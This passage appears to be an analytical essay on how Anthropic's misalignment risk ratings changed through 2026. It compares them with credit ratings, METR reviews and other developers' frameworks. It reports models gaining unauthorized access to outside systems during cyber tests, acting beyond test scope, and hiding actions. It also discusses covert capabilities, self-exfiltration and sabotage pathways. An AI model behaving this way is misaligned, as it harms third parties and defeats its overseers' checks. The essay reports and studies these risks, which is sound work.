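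The three downgrades were not independent warnings, because all three agencies were looking at the same budget forecasts and many of the same political fights. Each also announced its concern months before it acted. Federal debt grew a great deal between 2011 and 2025, so Moody's was rating a weaker borrower than S&P had, but someone who had followed the debt figures had little reason to worry more in May 2025, when Moody's acted, than in April.

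### Where the comparison with AI risk fails

S&P's study covers 3,556 defaults over 44 years, enough to show how often BBB companies have defaulted. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, and the purpose of rating their risk is to prevent them. Even in credit, there are few defaults to learn from among companies with safer ratings. In 2024, one of roughly 1,850 BBB companies defaulted. A developer that rates one set of models a year would need centuries to collect as many observations, and the models would keep changing.

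Credit agencies also have competitors. An investor who doubts S&P can look at Moody's and Fitch, and the company that issues the bonds doesn't choose its own rating. The agencies have a conflict of interest, since issuers normally pay them, but an AI developer that rates its own models is both issuer and agency, and it also writes the scale. A developer could publish outlooks, as the agencies do, to warn readers of a possible change before the evidence is complete, but readers would then have to trust its forecast of its own future ratings as well as its current ones.

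The lack of a market price may be the most serious gap. A bondholder who thinks an agency is too slow to downgrade a bond can sell it, and others can see that disagreement in the price, but people exposed to a catastrophic risk can't sell their exposure. A developer's share price is a poor substitute because most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company, and a report that its models had become more capable could raise the price.

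## Anthropic's misalignment ratings from October 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic rates its models in words that it has never publicly tied to numbers, so readers can learn what the words mean only by comparing how it uses them across documents. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it rated misalignment risk in a pilot report, two Risk Reports, an update on one model, and several system cards, which are the long descriptions it publishes with new models.

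| Date | Rating | System covered | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible | models in use in summer 2025, chiefly Opus 4 | the model's abilities and behavior, and the safeguards around it |
| February 2026 | very low but not negligible | all models, chiefly Opus 4.6 | no dangerous coherent goals, and too little skill at deception to invalidate the evidence |
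| April 7, 2026 | very low, but higher than for previous models | Mythos Preview | some willingness to take misaligned actions to finish hard tasks |
| June 2026 | very low (the summary first said "low") | that month's system card | Anthropic corrected the summary |
| August 14, 2026 | low | chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | more uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| August to November 2026 | low | Fable and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable and Mythos 5.2 | unchanged |

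The verbal rating changed once, in August, but the risk probably changed more often, since most rows cover newer and more capable models than the row above.

### Three versions of "very low"

Anthropic doesn't seem to use the small words in these phrases to mark different levels of risk. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the risk "not fully negligible" on the company's research blog, while Anthropic (2025) wrote "not completely negligible" in the full document. Both phrases give the same rating of the same models, so the change to "not negligible" in February, without an adverb, was probably not a revision either.

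Anthropic also meant its first rating to describe the situation in early summer 2025. It relied mostly on evidence up to August 20, about ten weeks before publication.

The February rating covered a newer model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic supported it with four claims: experience with earlier models gave no strong reason to expect dangerous goals, tests of the new model's behavior found none, the model couldn't have undermined those tests, and it had limited ability to reason out of sight or carry out long tasks. The last two claims depend on limits to the model's abilities, so they get weaker as models become more capable, even if no model ever misbehaves. A reader in February could therefore have expected the rating to rise at some point.

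Some of the evidence already pointed toward higher risk. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others in certain tests when instructed to pursue one narrow objective. Anthropic kept its rating at "very low", but Axios gave it as "low, but not negligible", omitting the "very". Someone who relied on that story would have seen "low" in both February and August.

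In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had shown some willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, hidden what they did. The company didn't think this meant a significantly higher risk of serious harm, so it kept its rating at "very low" but added that the risk was higher than for previous models.

The new model prompted this revision, which kept the rating at "very low". The added phrase shows the direction of the change but not its size, which is hard to guess. Mowshowitz describes the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth. Capability isn't the same as risk, but half of February's argument relied on the model's limits, so a large jump should have raised the estimate noticeably. By summer the estimate was probably closer to the top of "very low" than it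 had been in February, so a smaller increase would have been enough to move it above that range. A reader who raised their own estimate in April because of the new model should not have raised it again for the same reason in August.

The June system card shows why it is useful to check for corrections. Its summary gave the risk as "low" until Anthropic changed the word to "very low". The simplest explanation is that the first wording was a mistake. But anyone who saved the first version would have dated the rise to June, attributed it to a new model, and seen no change when comparing that copy with the August report.

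### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic attributed the August change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, which came to light over several months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 gains unauthorized access to a third party's system during a test |
| July 15 | Coverage date of the August Risk Report |
| Late July | Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions during a British government test |
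| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents of unauthorized access |
| August 4 | The British testers publish their incident report |
| August 14 | Anthropic raises its misalignment rating to "low" |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident, the fourth |
| October 23 | Anthropic and the British testers publish analyses of the late-July incident |

In the incidents that Anthropic itself disclosed, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems belonging to other organizations. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that released models have, which is normal in tests of this kind. In the test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Those actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*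 (2026). AISI (2026) called the incident serious but reported no real-world harm.

These counts don't measure the rate in ordinary use. Nine in 43 is about 21%, while Anthropic's first search found one incident in about 47,000 test runs. The two figures come from tests under different conditions, and in both the testers had switched off safeguards that most customers' models have.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It noted that Anthropic's system cards had already described both problems. The second is close to what Anthropic had reported about Mythos Preview in April. The incidents therefore revealed little about the models' tendencies that a careful reader of the system cards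 didn't know, but they did show that those tendencies could affect people outside a laboratory, which no system card could have established.

Rep. Casar's office had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, but there was a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which is fairly good evidence that the list is now complete for Anthropic's own testing.

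The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the center of the February rating. Anthropic didn't yet know about the incident when it published that rating, "very low but not negligible". If Anthropic rated February again, it would have to take the incident into account. It appears not to have published a new rating for this risk, although it did restate one of its other February ratings.

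### The eight claims behind the August rating

The August argument starts from a formula that adds up the expected harm from three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Of the two unknown kinds, pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in some. For each kind, the company multiplies the probability, the harm and the share of the harm that nobody prevents.

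Anthropic then makes eight claims, and Mowshowitz responds to each.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgment | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | unlikely | probably right for now, but the evidence comes from tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | low | reasonable if it counts only catastrophes |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | very unlikely | agrees, but doubts several of the arguments |
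| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | low | probably right, but weakly argued |
| 5. Somebody would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | likely | skeptical |
| 6. Somebody would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | somewhat likely | disagrees |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | yes | disagrees |
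| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | low | his guess too, but not obvious |

"Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to get around the people and systems that check on it, without leaving signs. Claim 1 matters most because much of the other evidence comes from searches that found no trouble. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

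Claim 3 shows how much depends on it. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, none of which earns more than "unlikely" by itself:

- experience with earlier models ("unlikely")
- experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly ("somewhat unlikely")
- the way Anthropic trained these particular models ("somewhat unlikely")
- the alignment assessment, a set of tests of the models' behavior ("unlikely")

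Weaker lines of evidence can be combined to support a stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that such misalignment exists, and each of four lines halves the odds. The chance falls to about 1.5%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the models can hide it, in which case the four lines provide no evidence and the chance stays at 20%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 3.4%, more than twice as high. These numbers are invented, but a modest doubt about Claim 1 would outweigh a good deal of extra testing.

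Anthropic rates the expected harm "low" in Claims 2 and 4 but concludes that the overall risk is "very low". These ratings can be consistent, because Claim 5 multiplies those harms by the share that nobody prevents. If "likely" meant 55–80%, as on the American intelligence scale, the remaining share would be 20–45%. That would reduce the risk by a factor of 2.2 to 5, about one ordinary step on most published scales. Anthropic doesn't have to follow the American scale, though, so this only shows that the arithmetic could work.

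Claim 8 is harder to reconcile with the overall rating of "very low". It covers engineered misalignment, which someone puts into a model on purpose and which adds to the total risk. Mowshowitz argues that if this part is "low", the total can't be "very low". He is right if both ratings use the same scale, but they may not. In February, Anthropic described all its risks as "low", including three it had just rated "very low". If Claim 8 uses "low" that loosely, the contradiction disappears, but readers can't be sure what "low" means elsewhere in the document.

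The dispute over Claim 7 is about what Anthropic's list of eight pathways to catastrophe leaves out, rather than the eight it includes. These include sabotage of safety research, a model copying itself out of the company's control, and interference with decisions in major governments. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic worked out its answers to those eight in particular, so its success with them is little evidence of how it would handle a ninth. The incidents support him to some extent, since Anthropic raised the rating because of events in cybersecurity tests, and the eight pathways don't deal directly with cyber risk.

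The rated event had also become narrower since February. The February threat model included models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". According to Mowshowitz, the August one explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. A narrower event should have a lower risk, other things being equal, so the rise would have been a little larger than the published words suggest if Anthropic had kept February's definition. Mowshowitz thinks the exclusion is a mistake because recent failures at OpenAI caused mostly incidental harm.

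### Why Anthropic chose "low"

Anthropic argued for a rating of "very low", then published "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" and said the arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Mowshowitz describes the reasoning as an abundance of caution in the face of increased uncertainty.

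A rating of expected harm has to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, so it is misleading to call that allowance caution. Suppose the risk is 1 unit if Anthropic's argument holds and 100 units if it is badly wrong. The expected risk is about 2 units if the argument has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and about 6 units if the chance is 5%. A threefold rise in risk, which is an ordinary step, therefore takes an increase of only four percentage points in that chance. Several incidents that surprised the company could easily justify that increase.

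On this reading, "very low" describes the risk if the argument is sound, and "low" describes the risk after allowing for the chance that it isn't. Even Mowshowitz accepts that version, writing that he would still choose "low" if he believed all the claims, because the whole model could be wrong. He mainly disputes that "very low" was ever defensible.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument:

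- models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes
- their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow
- they may recognize tests more often than it believes
- some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects

Each of these limitations would make the true risk higher than the argument implies. An assessor who knows that her likely errors all understate the risk should raise her estimate before publishing it. The same limitations applied to some degree in February, so part of August's increase looks overdue. A reader who accepts this should also raise their estimate of the February risk a little, even though Anthropic has not changed that rating.

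Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides.

This kind of disagreement is to be expected if the estimate was near the boundary between two ratings, or if people hadn't agreed where that boundary was. Kent's colleagues had the second problem in 1951, and Anthropic may have had both. In either case, a rating of "low" doesn't show how many of the people involved would have written "very low".

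The reviewer was one of the models under assessment, and it acknowledged that conflict of interest at the start of its review. It called the chapter candid and largely faithful. That praise is weak evidence, because a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one might both produce it. The criticisms are more useful, because people at Anthropic could check them. The reviewer described one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports", pointed to repeated failures of a measure for keeping certain material out of training data, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one informative incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the chapter anyway, adding that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

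Anthropic based the new rating on incidents disclosed in August, although the report covers its models as of July 15. It published the report before it had finished studying the incidents, and as of September 9 it was still planning its assessment of the British transcripts.

On August 14, a reader who had followed the news on July 30 and August 4 therefore learned little more about the incidents, but could learn that Anthropic's staff found them worrying enough to argue over the rating, and that Model 2 existed.

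### Two other ratings in the same report

The August report also changed its words for two other risks, for different reasons.

For the first, Anthropic restated a rating it had already published. In February it had rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, after finding that its filters had been off on its contractor platforms, it wrote that the February risk had really been "low". (The restatement almost certainly concerns this rating, because the one for new kinds of weapons was already "low".)

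The Next Web reports that a scan of the affected conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A rating describes what could have happened, though. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and if only one person in 100,000 had been looking for help with such a weapon, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50,000 was. That person would still have had to try, get useful answers and succeed, which is why the risk was "low".

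The published risk rating rose one step between February and August, but the corrected rating was "low" both times, since Mowshowitz reports that the August report describes the current biological risk as low but not negligible. Anthropic kept the rating up even though the filters were working again, explaining that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had also learned in April that a few contractors had been using its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

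The chapter on weapons also gives numerical estimates, which are rare in these reports. For new kinds of weapons, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that a successful weapon would then be used at 5–20% per decade. Its overall estimate was between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. That range is consistent with about ten such groups, because multiplying the three low estimates by ten gives 1 in 20,000 and multiplying the three high estimates by ten gives 1 in 50.

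Anthropic called this sequence of events "highly unlikely". British intelligence analysts use the same phrase for 10–20%, which is at least five times Anthropic's highest figure. Anthropic's range also spans a factor of 400, far more than any one-step change in a rating. The range can't define "low" because it estimates how likely the catastrophe is, not how much Anthropic's models add to the danger. It does suggest how uncertain the company may be when it gives ratings without numbers. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low, partly because he expects large nations to try more often than that.

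The other rating concerns automated research and development, the danger that AI speeds up technical progress, including progress in AI itself, beyond what society can handle. In August Anthropic called this risk "low", with less confidence than before. The February summary had called it "very low", so on the wording alone this risk rose by the same step as misalignment, though most coverage treated the rating as unchanged. In November, the evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low.

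The evidence points to both a real change and more doubt. In February, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the necessary research. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The company judged that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning.

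Anthropic's measurements of its newest model, Model 2, were inconsistent. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz translates into roughly a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing past problems from Anthropic's own research, it solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed about a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level. Given these results, it is fair to call the rating "low, with less confidence" but not "unchanged."

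### How the coverage explained the change

Most people who heard about the August rating learned of it from news stories, which gave different explanations for the change.

Axios attributed the new rating to "recent cybersecurity incidents" and didn't mention that Anthropic thought its arguments still supported the old one. Its readers would have concluded that the incidents had shown the models to be more dangerous. Axios also connected the phrase "less confident in this assessment" to Model 2. In Anthropic's report, the phrase refers to the judgment about whether AI was already doubling the pace of research, so a reader could have mistaken doubt about that measurement for doubt about Model 2's safety.

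SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gave the same cause but mislabeled the risk. It called misalignment "Threat Model 2", said it covered "smaller hazards", and put catastrophes such as biological weapons in a separate category. In Anthropic's report, misalignment is the first threat model, and the rating is about catastrophic harm. SiliconANGLE's readers would have thought that a minor risk had increased slightly.

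It also dated Anthropic's disclosure of the three incidents to June, although the story it linked to was from July 31. The error matters because a June disclosure would have come well before the coverage date of July 15, removing the awkward overlap between the rating and its reasons. Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the label and the date, crediting SiliconANGLE. A reader who saw the same details in both might have taken the second story as confirmation of the first.

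The Next Web's explanation for the change was the closest to the document's own. It quoted the line about the old rating and concluded that Anthropic had raised the number "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". It was right about the uncertainty, but the incidents were evidence, and they made the company trust its argument less. The Next Web also thought the misalignment rating was the wrong headline and that the missing bioweapon filters were the most serious matter in the report. That view is reasonable for a reader who wants to know how far to trust Anthropic's ratings in general, because the filters had been off while the company was publishing reassuring ratings of that same risk.

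Mowshowitz went through the claims one by one and was the only one of these writers to offer his own rating. He called "very low" misleading at best, accepted "low" as the minimum, and leaned toward "medium", though he noted that nobody has strict definitions of the three words. One of his reasons was that Anthropic had just restated its February weapons rating, which suggested to him that there might be other errors. The restatement is a good reason to trust the company's methods less, but it is not direct evidence about misalignment, which is a different risk.

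The report as a whole changed his views in two directions. He became somewhat less confident that the risk was low, because he had assumed Anthropic would present its best arguments and had expected them to be stronger. This was consistent, since strong arguments would have reassured him. But he counted the report as moderately good news overall, because the company had disclosed embarrassing mistakes that it could have kept to itself.

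### The ratings after August

Anthropic kept the word "low" in its system cards for Fable and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, and Fable and Mythos 5.2, the last of which came out in November. Fable is the generally released version of these models. By then, Anthropic and AISI had each published analyses of the incidents, and in October Jurkovic and two colleagues at METR had reviewed the misalignment chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

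If the rating rose in August because of uncertainty, these studies should have reduced some of that uncertainty, and the rating could then have come down. There are at least three possible explanations for why it didn't. The studies may have confirmed the worry, they may not have reduced the doubt about the argument, or they may have been reassuring while the newer models added enough risk to cancel that out. The unchanged rating is consistent with all three, so a reader would have to look at the reasons given for each model to choose between them.

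Anthropic appears not to have published another Risk Report by early December 2026. It expects to issue one every three to six months, so the next should appear by mid-February 2027.

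## Checking a rating against outside reviews and other developers' scales

When Anthropic kept its misalignment rating at "low" through the autumn of 2026, most readers had no way to judge whether the word still fit. Outside reviews can help. METR, the evaluator that agreed with the "low" rating for automated research, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the 2025 pilot. Readers can also look at how OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar dangers, but those companies mostly grade what a model can do, while Anthropic grades risk.

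### What METR saw and what Anthropic could change

A second opinion is worth more if the reviewer saw more than the public did, and if the company couldn't block an unwelcome one.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | On the word | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | unredacted drafts, internal documents, answers to its questions | review before publication; changed nothing | agreed | whether the model could hide bad motives |
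| February report, automated research (May 2026) | a private supplement on the evidence | redaction and veto; used neither | agreed with "very low" | whether the argument supported the word |
| August report, misalignment (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | redaction and veto; used neither | agreed the risk was low | the method |
| August report, automated research (November 2026) | a private version of the report and extensive internal data | redaction, which METR could disclose | agreed with "low" | whether the models had crossed a threshold |

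A company's veto over publishing a review matters even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews that weren't blocked. In the spring, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published.

The pilot shows that a reviewer with access to details can prompt a developer to correct its report. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic looked again when METR asked for details, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was important because a model that has learned to keep misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought is harder to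 catch by reading it. METR still thought that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in writing, which slightly lowered its confidence. But it considered this unlikely and thought the model was too limited to pose a significant sabotage risk.

An earlier draft of METR's pilot review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, while the published version contains 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic dealt with many of the objections before publication, so the published count understates how much METR and Anthropic had disagreed.

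The reviewers of the August misalignment chapter had much less to work with. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report, whereas Mythos 5 could read internal messages and code when it reviewed its own assessment in the same chapter. Someone who has only the document can find faulty steps in it, but can't easily tell what is missing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. The review's agreement therefore gives some reassurance about the reasoning but very little about the facts.

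Anthropic announced better terms on October 15. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company kept no veto over their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers got a better-informed opinion than in the spring, but they mostly have to take it on trust.

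Reviews also arrive late. METR published its review of the February report on May 8, a month after Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview. The review explicitly excludes that model, so its "very low" rating didn't apply to Anthropic's newest model at the time. The November review likewise covers models as of July 15.

### A weak argument for the right word

METR's sharpest criticism was of the automated research section in the February report. METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on that section's evidence. It agreed with the rating because its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

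The argument it criticized rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further problems:

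- Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them but not with the people who had given the reassuring answer.
- Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question.
- Anthropic introduced the survey to employees as one of its main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of capability in or out, and in one table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
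- Earlier METR experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

METR also disputed Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. It pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. In its table of claims, METR marked Anthropic's inference "uncertain" but marked "agree" for the conclusion that the risk was very low.

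These objections remove a reason for believing that the risk was low, which returns the reader to the view she held before she read that reason. They are not evidence that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought.

Suppose a reader first thought there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 was dangerously good at research, and Anthropic's survey lowered her estimate to 2%. METR's harsh review then convinces her that the survey should only have divided her odds by 1.5, which puts her back at about 7%. If METR's tests and the uneventful months of public use then divide her odds by five, she ends at about 1.5%, slightly below the 2% she held before the review.

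A weak argument does raise the estimated risk, however, if the reader expected a better one. If a developer with a safe model would publish a strong argument half the time, and one with an unsafe model only a quarter of the time, a weak argument multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.5. Mowshowitz became less confident for this reason after reading the August report. The effect is smaller if the developer seems to have made little effort, and a survey of 16 people looks more like haste than like a failed search for good evidence.

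### The same word for different numbers

METR's agreement with a rating doesn't show that METR and the developer had the same probability in mind. In the pilot review, METR calls the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the assessment, apparently seeing no difference worth marking. Someone who quoted the summary in 2025 and then saw METR accept "low" for misalignment in October 2026 would think its view hadn't changed, while someone who had quoted the assessment would think its rating had risen.

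The February review's one hint about numbers is METR's recommendation to add a survey answer closer to "very low", for which it suggested "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". So METR seems to associate "very low" with a chance under 1%, at least for whether a model has a certain ability. A catastrophe would need several more things to go wrong, so its probability should be lower still, but METR doesn't give a figure.

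Suppose Anthropic uses "very low" to mean one in 10,000, while a reviewer would accept the phrase for anything under one in 100. The reviewer could believe the risk is 50 times as large as Anthropic does and still write "agree". That hidden gap could matter more to someone deciding whether to pay for protection than a public disagreement between two people who call the risk "very low" and "low" because they estimate it at 0.9% and 1.1%. A reviewer could remove most of this ambiguity by giving its own numerical range before seeing Anthropic's wording.

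### A warning threshold and a low risk

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models "were low", but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for that threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The company must observe or expect that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

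*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a companion study, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. On a ratio scale, the middle of that range is almost exactly 2. If the policy's baseline was about the same as METR's, the odds that the pace had passed the policy's twofold threshold were roughly even. The estimate describes October, so the odds for July were probably somewhat lower.

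Others placed the company differently. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence, concluded that the company had already met it. These assessments differ on which side of the threshold the company's pace falls, but a pace of 1.9 is hardly less dangerous than one of 2.1.

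A crossed threshold and a "low" rating can both be right, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The two also cover different risks, since METR's "low" was about catastrophes from the models that existed in July, while much of the danger from faster research lies in the models that research will produce.

Thresholds can change too. In February, Anthropic argued that its model couldn't replace entry-level researchers. Its July policy instead measures the pace of progress, which is much closer to what METR had said was missing. Anthropic lists the updated threshold among the policy changes in its August report. The ratings "not crossed" in February and "plausibly crossed" for July therefore refer to different thresholds.

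### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind state risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

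In cybersecurity, OpenAI would rate a model High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also commits to having them during development.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which are points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. The levels cover misuse (such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), AI research and misalignment. The company's tests also have alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model may soon reach one of these levels.

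These labels leave out safeguards on purpose, because their job is to determine which safeguards the company needs. OpenAI does judge the remaining risk when it decides whether its protections are good enough, but the answer is a yes or a no and not a word on a scale. Anthropic has thresholds as well and publishes risk words in addition. The same event can affect the two kinds of statement differently:

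| What happens | Capability threshold | Risk word |
|---|---|---|
| A new model can do more | may be crossed | may rise, unless safeguards improve as much |
| Somebody switches off a filter | no change | should rise |
| Staff give the model access to more sensitive systems | no change | should rise |
| The tests stop distinguishing between models | the company may treat it as crossed, to be safe | may rise because of the doubt |

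Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters belong in the second row. The models had the same capabilities with or without the filters, so no capability threshold would have shown the failure, but the corrected risk rating was one step higher.

### "Could not rule out"

In 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in a coming model. The statement was only about what the model might be able to do, with no estimate of how likely that was, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim that the risk of cyberattacks was now critical. Sherman Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for cases like this, where nobody can defend a number.

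How worrying "could not rule out" should be depends on the tests behind it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is Critical. If OpenAI's tests would clear 70% of the models that lack the capability and wrongly clear 5% of those that have it, failing to clear the model raises her estimate to about 14%. If the tests have become too easy and now clear only 20% of the models that lack the capability, the same failure raises it to only about 6%. The phrase therefore becomes weaker evidence as the tests become too easy, even though companies will have to use it more often.

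OpenAI has acted on this kind of doubt before. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it met the threshold. If OpenAI treats the new model as Critical, its framework requires stronger protections, and the risk could even fall below the old model's. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year. With the old model, 4% would succeed without safeguards, and safeguards block half of those, which leaves two successes. With the new model, 20% would succeed without safeguards, but OpenAI limits it to vetted users and blocks 95% of those, which leaves one. Expected harm would still rise if each success did more than twice as much damage, which is quite possible for a model that opens new routes to harm.

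A reader can't directly compare the labels of different developers. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes how much harm to expect once the safeguards are in place, so the same model could earn both.

Comparisons are fairer when one outsider applies the same method to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had no right to approve the report. METR cautioned that the exercise was a pilot and wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

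## Writing a notice of revision

Anyone who wanted to understand why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 needed the company's 186-page report, its later posts about the incidents, and METR's reviews. Within the report, Anthropic split the explanation among the summary of findings on page 9, the changed thresholds on page 13, and the overall assessment of misalignment risk on page 71. A developer could fit the essentials on one page in a notice of revision, a short statement that announces a changed rating and explains the change.

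### Rules that other assessors already follow

The most useful rule is in ICD 203, where ODNI tells American intelligence analysts to state whether each major judgment agrees with earlier published analysis, departs from it, or covers a topic for the first time. The explanation can be short, but analysts should avoid boilerplate and make clear "how new information or different reasoning led to the judgments". Readers need to know whether the information or the reasoning changed. The CIA changed its view on the origin of COVID-19 after only re-examining old intelligence, and the public learned this from an unnamed source.

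The rule doesn't require analysts who write recurring reports, such as daily crisis bulletins, to mention that a judgment is unchanged. This exception suits AI developers poorly because they usually rate a newer model each time. Using the same word again is therefore a new finding, and the developer should give a reason for it.

The IPCC asks its authors for a "traceable account" of each main finding. The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues describes this as an explanation, in the chapter text, of the evidence for the finding and how far experts agree. The summary for policymakers points to the chapter sections, so a reader who doubts a "likely" can trace it back to the studies. But a traceable account explains a rating at one date. To explain a change, authors would have to compare two accounts and mark the differences. The IPCC came close to this for its estimate of past warming, but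 not for its rating of the human role in warming.

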